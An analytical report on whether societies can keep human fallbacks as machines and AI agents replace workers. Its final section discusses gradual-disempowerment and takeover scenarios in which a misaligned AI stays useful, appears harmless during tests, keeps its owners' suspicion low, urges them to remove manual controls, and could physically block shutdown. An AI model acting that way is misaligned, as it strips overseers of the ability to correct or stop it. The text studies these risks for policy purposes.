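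The Air Force later studied what it would take to build another 194 aircraft. The War Zone's *Here's the F-22 Production Restart Study the USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018) reports a start-up cost of $9.869 billion in 2016 dollars. Refurbishing the tools accounted for $228 million, or about 2 percent. Reapproving suppliers of parts and materials would have cost $1.218 billion, and redesign $5.768 billion. Saving the tools had evidently solved only a small part of the problem. The later study covered more work than the earlier estimate, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much the price rose while the line was closed. The Air Force decided not to restart the line. The Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22* reports that each new aircraft would have cost about $200 million in addition to the start-up cost.

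### Skills that fade

Restoring manual work also gets harder as people forget how to do it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who can switch freely to AI but lose skill while using it. To return to independent work, they have to relearn what they have lost, which takes more effort the longer they have used AI. A group's average skill can be a poor guide to whether it will return. If two groups have the same average skill and the same number of AI users, one may return while the other does not, depending on whether the skilled people are the ones still working without AI.

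*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, people who stop exploring problems for themselves can pass a tipping point, after which their ability stays low even if they give up AI, and they may need active retraining. AI that helps people explore, rather than exploring for them, has the opposite effect. Both models are theoretical, and neither includes an estimate of how quickly a real workforce would lose its skills.

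An employer may not think those skills worth maintaining. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can give work to a worker even though AI would do it better. The firm loses some output now but has a more skilled person available if the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs that backup less. Workers can also take their skills to another employer, so the firm that trained them may not get the benefit.

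However, competition for staff sometimes encourages firms to build workers' skills, because firms that can't offer higher pay may attract good workers with jobs that do so. Singh and colleagues find that this can lead firms to invest most in their more skilled workers, while firms concerned only with having a backup would train the least skilled. They also cite ways to keep people in practice, such as requiring them to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI.

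### Making owners count the harm

The most direct remedy is to make owners pay for the harm they cause. In the worked example, an owner who was liable for all 300 a day would face the full expected loss of 1,625 and would keep the control. Liability for a tenth of the harm would be just enough, but only because the owner was already close to keeping the control. If keeping it cost 1,500, the owner would have to be liable for about 245 of the 300.

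Real liability often falls short of that. Victims have to prove what caused the harm, which is hard in cases like the ambulance delayed by a robotaxi. Companies also dispute which of them was at fault. Delta sued CrowdStrike after the 2024 software failure, putting its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the slow recovery. If every vehicle in a fleet failed at once, the fleet's owner might go bankrupt before paying anyone.

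Insurance can help with bankruptcy, but it may weaken the owner's reason to prepare. If a policy covered all the lost income in the example, the owner's expected loss would fall from 950 to 500, the cost of the refit alone. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging 450 less for a vehicle with a working control. Insurers have long taken an interest in how their customers run machines; the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to check the boilers it insured. Insurers are more reluctant to cover failures that hit everyone at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude some losses from attacks backed by governments.

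A mandate avoids the need to prove harm or calculate a premium, and it can deal with a failure that affects every owner, but it still has to be funded. The US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a radio navigation system, in 2010, when ships and aircraft could use GPS satellites instead. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. A later study for another government agency estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Loran-C was much less accurate and couldn't have prevented all of that loss, but the comparison suggests that even a modest backup might have been worth its price. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup within two years, provided that money was available, but the deadline passed without one.

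Governments and other customers can also pay for a reserve. Some electricity markets make capacity payments to power stations for being ready to generate, even when their power isn't needed. Banerjee and Wang propose charging firms that automate and giving the money to firms that keep their teams. They point out that California and China already require carmakers that sell too few electric cars to buy credits from those that sell more. Under their proposal, the payments would end once every firm had restored its team, because each would then have enough business to keep it without help.

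### Reserves that fail

The main objection to all these remedies is that most reserves are never used. If 1,000 owners in the worked example each paid 1,000 to keep a control, about 25 would ever need it. The other 975 controls would be a waste in hindsight, though nobody could have known beforehand which ones. A regulator that required controls in every machine would also include many machines whose failure harms nobody and which can be refitted quickly. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where an idle machine does a lot of harm to other people, or where many machines could fail together.

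A reserve may also fail when someone needs it. During a winter storm in December 2022, almost a quarter of the generating capacity on PJM, the largest US power grid, was unavailable, even though PJM had been paying generators to be ready to supply power. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 2,000 ventilators in the US national stockpile were out of use because a maintenance contract had lapsed. Sometimes the event that creates the need also disables the backup. When Hurricane Sandy flooded part of New York in 2012, NYU Langone hospital lost both its normal and backup power, and staff had to evacuate about 300 patients.

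Unreliable controls are worth much less. If the control in the example worked only 60 percent of the time, it would prevent an expected loss of 975 rather than 1,625, and even society would be better off without it. Penalties can encourage owners to maintain a reserve, and PJM charged power companies well over $1 billion after the storm. Tests can reveal faults before an emergency, which is why American hospitals must run their backup generators under load every month.

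Paying for a reserve that people already use for something else may be better still. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet program, U.S. airlines promise the military aircraft and crews for emergencies in return for a share of the government's peacetime business. The aircraft otherwise carry ordinary passengers and cargo, so everyday customers pay for most of their upkeep, as they do with cash. In August 2021, the government called on 18 of these aircraft to help move people who had left Afghanistan.

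## Humanoid robots and software agents that use human interfaces

If robots and software agents use the stairs, levers and screens that people once used, owners might have an everyday reason to keep them. People could then return to them later. Similarly, airlines can keep aircraft ready for military emergencies because ordinary passengers pay for the planes.

### The compatibility argument

The argument depends on four claims:

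1. Machines can do useful work with tools and spaces made for people.
2. Fitting a machine to an existing site costs less than rebuilding the site around a simpler machine.
3. Owners will therefore leave stairs, handles, screens and keyboards in place.
4. With these in place, people can take the work back.

If all four hold, storage grids without aisles may belong to a period when robots were too clumsy to use aisles. A grocer with humanoid pickers could replace them with people within a week, because people can walk the same aisles.

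### Humanoids at work in late 2026

A humanoid robot has arms and a body roughly like a person's, and moves on legs or a wheeled base. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 in the year to that point. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Chinese companies made over 97 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of the year, according to *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (Chi and Zhang, 2026).

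Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing regular work. Most of the others were for entertainment. By comparison, factories use more than five million industrial robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

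The best-documented regular job for a humanoid robot is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes how Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility, lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. A pilot began in late 2023 and a commercial contract followed in June 2024. Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes.

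The Robot Report, a trade publication, gave Digit an award for reaching 100,000 totes in 2025. Even if the robots moved all of them in that year, together they averaged only about 275 a day, which one person could probably move in two or three hours. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO. The robots may at times have had no totes to move, so the average doesn't measure their speed, and neither Agility nor GXO has published an hourly rate.

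Agility reports nine customer facilities, but most have only a few robots. Its slides list eight of its Digit robots at the US plants of Schaeffler, a parts maker, while Schaeffler says three. Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours and about 98 percent accuracy at GXO "while on-task". Nobody publishes how often a person has to step in.

Financial filings are harder to embellish than press releases. Agility Robotics had $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Nexithon Technologies found that Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million, but according to GeekWire, the order depends on certain milestones and the customer is a related party.

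Larger deployments are still being planned or tested. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit will start at two more warehouses early in 2027. Brady's *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (2026) reports that GXO was testing humanoids from five makers by August. GXO has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 of its Apollo robots over four years, subject to successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

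Apollo reached 96 percent of the human work rate in warehouse tests, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). In a Chinese factory trial that Nexithon Technologies describes, PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or about one every 12.6 seconds. These results are good, but they don't measure how well the robots would work over a year with breakdowns, software updates and misshapen boxes.

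Robots do worse in surroundings that nobody has arranged for them. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). A robot at a Beijing convenience store can fetch drinks from a refrigerator but has trouble with a bag of potato chips (The World of Chinese, *Exit Stage Left*, 2026).

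Training humanoids is slow too. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes an April visit to a center in southern China where people steer humanoids through simple tasks to produce training data. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one might get one in 50. Better data can help a lot, though, as Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent shows. For now, humanoids can do useful work with human tools in a few narrow jobs.

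### Fitting the robot to the building

The case for a humanoid robot is strongest in an old building. Sacra, an investment research company, notes that the humanoid Digit can walk over ramps, curbs and dock plates that would stop wheeled robots. Sacra adds in *RaaS Expands Warehouse Customer Base* that Digit can fit into sites that are already partly automated. A company with five years left on its lease might well prefer using such a robot to rebuilding.

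Agility plans to rent out the next Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or about $107,000 a year over five years. Sacra puts the cost of an American warehouse worker at $50,000 to $60,000 a year for one shift, so Digit has to do the work of about two people to pay for itself. It could do that by working two shifts at close to human speed, but the tote count in Georgia doesn't show that it has. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has acknowledged that the company's humanoids have not yet produced a return.

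The argument also overlooks that some purpose-built robots fit existing buildings too. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads boxes from ordinary truck trailers. The delivery company DHL has reported rates of up to 700 boxes an hour. For the job in Georgia, a mobile robot with powered rollers on top could pass its tote straight to a conveyor of the right height, without any lifting. GXO seems interested in purpose-built machines. 商傳媒 reports that the company also plans to install autonomous pallet movers, robotic arms and sorting machines at its main American sites from early 2027.

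Humanoid robots do not necessarily use everything that a person would. Some of the humanoids at GXO have wheels instead of legs, so the owner has no reason to keep a staircase for them.

A robot can be compatible with human tools and still be unable to share a space with people. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* found that every working Digit was inside a cage or a separate zone because it could not detect people. This kept people out of spaces that suited them. Agility is designing the next version to work in shared areas. Even if that version fails, this kind of exclusion should be easy to reverse, because taking down a cage costs far less than putting aisles into a storage grid.

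### How an agent uses a screen

Software has its own version of the humanoid. A computer-using agent is an AI system that works other programs through the screen, as an office worker does. It typically repeats four steps:

1. Software captures an image of the screen and sends it to an AI model, along with the user's goal.
2. The model finds what it needs, such as a "Save" button, and chooses an action, such as clicking at a particular point or typing a name.
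3. The software carries out the click or keystrokes as if they came from a mouse and keyboard.
4. The software captures the screen again, and the model checks what has changed before choosing the next action.

The best-known test of this ability is OSWorld, introduced in 2024. Its 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, use ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best AI model at the time completed 12 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for its GPT-5.4 model on a corrected version of the test, and the company has released stronger models since.

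Agents have therefore caught up with people on this test, though the people were students who had not used some of the programs before. The score also reflects more than skill at using screens, because an agent may bypass the buttons when it has a choice. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that an agent could do about 15 percent of the tasks by typing commands into a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with short scripts in another 30 percent.

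Agents that work through a screen are slow. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study of the same tasks, found that agents could take tens of minutes on work that people finish in a few. The model spent most of that time planning and checking between actions. Newer models are probably faster, but agents still have to stop and check the screen after almost every step.

### Connecting without a screen

The alternative is an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends commands directly to another. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI systems to such interfaces. A service gives the AI system a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. To change a customer's address, the AI system might call an "update address" tool with the customer's number and the new address, and receive a confirmation.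 The AI system doesn't have to find a button on a page, so it can still make the change if the page is redesigned.

Suppose a company has to correct 200 addresses. An agent that needs 12 on-screen actions per address, at four seconds each, would take two hours and 40 minutes. With one half-second direct request per address, the job would take less than two minutes. These numbers are invented, but direct requests would still be faster if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

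Screens remain useful to agents where a program's API is incomplete. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) tested agents on a set of realistic websites and found that those able to use both browsing and APIs outperformed those limited to APIs, and beat those limited to browsing by more than 20 percentage points. The models in that study are now old, but many programs still have functions that are available only through a screen.

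The compatibility argument therefore has opposite problems in robotics and software. Robots are still poor at using human tools, but rebuilding a warehouse is expensive, so owners have reason to wait for better robots. Software agents use screens about as well as people do, but a programmer may be able to bypass the screen in a few days.

### Which way design is moving

Some new services already bypass the screens built for people. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol that lets ChatGPT send an order directly to a shop's systems. At launch, the shopper still had to confirm the purchase in the chat but didn't have to open the shop's checkout page.

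Retailers that sell to people have good reasons to keep their websites, which carry advertising and encourage browsing. But they may not want software agents to use those sites, even when the agents can. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site on behalf of users. If agents have to use a separate interface, their activity gives retailers no reason to keep the human one.

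Screens that only employees use are less protected from removal. Once an insurer's software agents handle claims through an API and its last clerks have left, the insurer gains nothing from maintaining a claims screen, and no customer will complain if it is removed.

Buildings are changing more slowly, and GXO is adding humanoids to warehouses where people still work. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a possible future in which smart robots work autonomously in dark factories. A humanoid there might use stairs and door handles but wouldn't need lighting, heating, toilets or fresh air, so an owner could keep the stairs and handles and still make the building unfit for human workers. Brady reports that GXO is already working on humanoids for freezers at minus 32 degrees.

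### A transitional stage?

The main objection is that compatibility with human interfaces is worthwhile only while people and machines share a site. Once few people use the stairs, designers will leave them out of the next building. Factories changed in a similar way when they adopted electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. Later they gave each machine its own motor, removed the shafts and laid out new buildings to suit the flow of work.

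American factories were slow to electrify. The economist Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied only about half of the factories' mechanical power by 1920, some four decades after the first power stations opened. Owners with usable steam-era buildings had little reason to abandon them. The old layout was transitional, but it lasted long enough that a worker could have spent a whole career in it.

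IBM introduced its 3270 terminal in 1971, and some banks, insurers and government offices still use software that imitates its text screens. The programs behind those screens work, and rewriting them is expensive and risky. For years, companies have bought "robotic process automation", software that follows a script to type into such screens. This is the closest precedent for the compatibility argument, because software that could use the human screen gave owners one more reason to keep it.

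AI may both extend and weaken that protection. An agent can operate an old screen without a script, but coding agents also make it cheaper to rewrite the program behind the screen. If the interface survived because replacing it was expensive, it becomes more likely to be removed as that cost falls.

New York's subway has kept some old controls working by continuing to use them. In 2015 its operator showed staff at a control tower near West 4th Street setting signals and points with levers from the 1930s. Manufacturers no longer supported the equipment, so the subway had to make its own spare parts. Staff were at the levers around the clock, so someone noticed when one failed. On London's Docklands railway, where the automatic trains did not need the trackside indicators, a broken indicator stayed dark.

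A machine that uses a human interface will keep only the parts it needs in working order. A humanoid robot that opens a door every day will reveal a broken handle, but perhaps not a dead light bulb.

The objection is therefore convincing for new software, which owners can replace within a few years, but much weaker for existing buildings, which can last for decades. Workplaces designed for people will probably survive longest where a company has already paid for them and robots can work in them well enough.

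### Who is left to use the handle

Keeping the human interface makes it very easy for a person to take over some tasks from an agent. A user watching an agent fill in a form can take the mouse and finish the job, with everything the agent has entered still on the screen. If the agent works through an API instead, the user has no on-screen controls for taking over.

But the user also needs permission. If a company gives its agents their own accounts and cancels the clerks' accounts to save on licenses, the screen still works but no clerk can log in. The agents may also have taken on far more work than the clerks did, in which case restoring the accounts would not be enough for the clerks to take over again.

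A warehouse would more likely run short of people. GXO has about 150,000 employees, and Kelleher says he wants robots to help them rather than replace them. He also puts warehouse turnover at 25 percent a year. At that rate, a company of GXO's size that stopped hiring would have about 47,000 employees after four years without dismissing anyone. The real decline would probably be slower, since new workers tend to leave sooner than experienced ones. Warehouse skills are fairly quick to teach, so the company could rebuild its workforce if enough people wanted the jobs, but it could not do so in the week the robots stopped.

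For now, some robots work alongside a person who can do the same job. Fortune (2026) describes a cleaning service in Beijing whose robot can fold clothes, tidy shoes and change garbage bags, though one customer found it a bit too big for a small house. A human cleaner comes with the robot and can presumably finish the work if it breaks down, but the service would cost less to run if the robot could come alone.

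## From missing controls to loss of control over AI: the argument and its objections

Writers have worried for more than 150 years that people will rely on machines so heavily that stopping them would do too much harm. The modern worry is that companies and governments will remove the means of working without AI, and then be unable to correct an AI system that turns out to be misaligned, pursuing aims its users don't share. A household whose cleaning robot comes with a human cleaner isn't dependent in this way, because it can switch off the robot and still get a clean house.

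### From *Erewhon* to gradual disempowerment

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned most machinery. The novel includes extracts from the book that led to the ban. Its fictional author argues that people with no machines, and no knowledge of how to make them, would "become extinct in six weeks", and so proposes destroying only the machines that people can do without. The Erewhonians eventually scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler's argument is about dependence on tools in general, not the layout of workplaces, but it also mentions that those who use machinery wherever it is profitable seem to thrive best in competition.

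Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). The essay quotes a prediction by Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people, that the decisions needed to keep society running will become too complex for people to make, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning. In this version, people lose control because they no longer understand the work, even if nobody removes a lever or a switch.

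Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, and that these would spread through the economy by being useful. Eventually society might be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. The redesign here is organizational, since leaders may keep their formal authority as armies, police forces and government offices automate, but find that their orders have no effect.

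Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes the most physical version, the "production web". In this scenario, software takes over management, and companies then replace nearly all their workers with software and robots. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. They stop using ordinary currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors have no paper trail. By the time people want to stop the companies, their facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs".

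Critch also tells a variant in which banks keep up by automating, and regulators demand detailed reports. The variant ends just as badly despite the reports, because governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied the idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and that this need will weaken as AI takes over those roles. They focus on the removal of people from jobs and decisions, and say little about buildings or machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen inside an institution. If managers see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, they have good reason to remove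 it. People then lose the ability to make such judgments and can no longer contest the machine's decisions.

These works are scenarios and arguments, and they contain almost no measurements of how quickly people lose the ability to work without machines or how much restoring that ability costs.

### Five premises

Put together, they suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Competition rewards companies that remove human-operable interfaces.
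2. When an AI system has to stop, people can't take over its work in the time the crisis allows.
3. Restoring the interfaces, and the workforce to use them, is slow and expensive.
4. Switching the AI off therefore means losing the service it provides.
5. If the AI is misaligned, the prospect of that loss stops people from correcting it.

The argument fails if any premise is false, so each premise needs its own defense. It could also hold for some services but not others.

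### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition will push people out so easily. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organizations have to change their habits, staff and layouts to benefit from it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think companies will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader and the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and closed.

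Markets do punish companies for errors that customers and regulators can see, but a missing control causes no errors while the automation works, and leaving it out saves the owner money every year. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a system in which a person approves every AI decision usually turns into rubber-stamping or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer other methods, such as audits, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers. These help people notice or stop a failure, but most don't help anyone carry on the work.

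The comparison with electricity also partly supports the premise, because factory owners did eventually remove the old shafts and belts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, likewise argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to expect loss of control later than to expect that it won't happen. It gives governments longer to write rules and companies longer to test their fallbacks, but it also leaves time for the last people who remember the manual method to retire. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies are among the institutions that Christiano worries about most.

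### Improvising in an emergency

People often manage better in a crisis than planners expect, as Hydro's staff did after the cyberattack. They also need to take over only the urgent part of an AI system's work at first.

But Hydro still had working machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an organization can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper doesn't present this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, experienced staff and rehearsed procedures would make an interruption less damaging.

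Whether people can take over in time depends on the service and on how well its owner has prepared. A warehouse that closes for a week may lose only sales, but a reactor needs cooling within hours. The premise is most likely to be true of services that people need continuously and that no longer employ anyone who has done the work by hand.

### Bombers and ventilators

Wartime industry is the best evidence that restoration can be quick. American carmakers built their last civilian cars of the Second World War in February 1942 and switched to aircraft, tanks and guns. On a smaller scale, General Motors and the ventilator company Ventec made 30,000 ventilators in about five months in 2020. If a government required hospitals or power grids to be operable by people again, and paid for it, the work might take much less time than under ordinary business conditions.

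Even with the government's support, though, some of the wartime work was slow. Ford began building a bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941. It completed its first bomber there about a year and a half later, and didn't reach a rate of roughly one an hour until 1944. That was a remarkable achievement, but if restoring a payment system took three years, people would have to go without one for a long time.

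The carmakers also had advantages that a heavily automated economy might lack. They employed many people who already knew factory work, and many of their machine tools could make more than one product. Civilians could keep driving their old cars while the factories made something else. A country that had switched off its AI would have to rebuild its workplaces while services it needed for the work, such as freight and banking, were disrupted. But it would have much better tools than Ford had, and perhaps some AI systems it still trusted.

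Politics would matter as much as engineering. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming a passive public. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the strikes, protests and laws that might slow it down. Jedlička cites the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s and the American screenwriters who won rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so if one fails, others might still be able to help. The criticism is fair, and the return of mechanical door handles shows that governments can reverse a design trend when the harm is visible and the part is cheap.

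However, Jedlička expects some people to defend the technology because their jobs or investments depend on it. In 1942 few Americans had a reason to oppose making bombers, but a proposal to switch off AI would face opposition from the people AI employed and served, as it does in Critch's story. Those people might be right that the shutdown would hurt them.

### Switching off part of the system

People may be able to stop using an AI system for some tasks without losing the whole service. The Erewhonians kept their older machines, and a hospital could likewise stop its AI from prescribing drugs but let it keep scheduling the cleaners. Doctors would have more work, but much less than if they had to run the entire hospital without the AI.

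A partial shutdown can also be a rehearsal. If a group of twenty hospitals switches off its AI in one of them for a week, the other nineteen can take any patients that hospital can't treat. The managers would learn which jobs people can still do and which controls are missing, with far less harm than if they found out in an emergency.

Partial shutdown works best if the fault is confined to the part that people switch off. If the problem is the AI's aims, the remaining functions may be dangerous too. An AI that can no longer prescribe drugs but still manages appointments can influence which patients see a doctor. Partial shutdown also requires separable parts, and owners may have given up that separation for efficiency.

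### Replacing one AI with another

The argument so far assumes that if people switched off an AI, they would have to do its work themselves. But a hospital that distrusts its AI could install a competitor's or go back to last year's version, without staff needing paper charts. Engineers already restore earlier versions of ordinary software when an update goes wrong. If this also works for AI, the missing controls matter much less, because the hospital can switch off one AI without losing the service.

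The replacement has to be both available and trustworthy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. They are discussing the misuse of AI, but it follows that a capable substitute will usually exist somewhere. Standard connections between AI systems and other software also make it easier for another AI to take over, even at a company that has made it harder for people to do so by removing its screens.

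A substitute also needs computers to run on. For example, three suppliers might each serve 100 hospitals and have enough computers to serve 125. If one has to switch off its AI, the other two can take on only 50 of its hospitals. The rest must wait for more computers or persuade other customers to accept a slower service. Each hospital that switches also has to give the new AI access to its records and equipment, and test it before relying on it. This might take a day for hospitals that have practiced the change, but could take months for the others.

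It is harder to establish that the replacement is trustworthy. An earlier version has a longer record, which is good evidence that it has no serious ordinary faults. The record is weaker evidence about the system's aims, since an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to gain power would also have a good record. Jedlička adds that early choices about training data and methods can pass from one version to its successors, so a flaw that people discover in the new version may also have been in the old one.

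A competitor's AI is a better choice if its makers built it differently. But AI companies use similar methods and much of the same data, and some train their models on the output of other companies' models. Christiano's *What failure looks like* warns that a system that seeks influence will perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. This worry applies to training in general, so if it is right, several companies could produce the same flaw independently. They would also have trouble checking for it, since people might need AI to inspect systems more sophisticated than they are, and the AI inspectors could have the same flaw.

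Suppose experts initially think any one company's AI has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous hidden flaw, and then they find one in the AI that runs the hospitals. If flaws arise independently, the competitor's AI still has only a 10 percent chance of having one, so switching to it is a good decision. If the companies share the methods that caused the flaw, the discovery might raise that chance to 60 percent. Switching could still be worthwhile, because two flawed systems may not cause trouble at the same time, but people would be unwise to assume it had solved the problem.

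Older, simpler software is often the most trustworthy replacement for an AI system. A program that fills hospital shifts by fixed rules may do it badly, but it has no aims of its own to hide. If somebody has maintained it, it could keep a service going while engineers investigate the AI. It would need enough regular use to justify its upkeep.

Replacing an AI system would not solve the problem that most concerns Critch, who compares competition to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and somebody else takes the lead. Similarly, a new AI under the same commercial pressure would continue to push people out of the work. This doesn't count against replacing a particular dangerous system, but a series of successful replacements could still leave people with less and less control.

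Critics and supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument disagree about how bad losing control to AI would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A co-author of the original paper responded to similar criticism in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). The co-author thinks, but is not certain, that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to stop something like an arms race.

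### Ordinary failure and misalignment

Much of the harm in these scenarios doesn't require a misaligned AI. If a data center burns down or an AI company goes bankrupt, the service stops, and patients miss treatment and shops run out of food because nobody can take over the work. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely still has a reason to keep a fallback. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", favor investment in resilience for other reasons.

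A misaligned AI may still provide excellent service, so people have to decide whether to stop it. Dependence on the AI makes them less willing to do so. Suppose that switching an AI off would cause 50 units of harm, and leaving a misaligned one running would cause 300. If its owners think there is a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned, the expected harm from leaving it on is 30, which is less than 50, so they leave it on. They should switch it off only if the chance is above about 17 percent. A good fallback that reduced the harm from switching off to 20 would lower that threshold to about 7 percent.

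The off switch works equally well in both cases, but owners without a fallback need much stronger evidence before they use it. A misaligned AI could avoid being switched off just by keeping their suspicion below 17 percent. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to do roughly this, by being useful and looking harmless. Such a system might advise its owners to remove their remaining manual controls, and it could truthfully tell them this would save money.

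Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would notice an AI was misaligned long before it became so important, because organizations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, it would soon be returned to its designers. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks whether society could respond to problems as they emerge. Developers can also retrain a model and swap in the corrected version with little or no interruption to the service.

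These are good reasons to expect that people will catch clumsy or obvious misalignment. They are less reassuring about a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test, and retraining helps only if developers know what to correct. Christiano adds that if companies fix every small failure promptly, society may never have a medium-sized failure that alarms people enough to reduce their dependence on AI. Responding late could also be difficult. One critic, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people will lose power completely but agrees that society would struggle to regain any of its main current safeguards if it lost them.

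Dependence is also only one way people could lose control of AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system "could clearly stop you" from taking it back. Manual controls, trained staff and replacement software help provide alternatives, but they would do little against an AI system that could use weapons or the police to keep people away from the controls.
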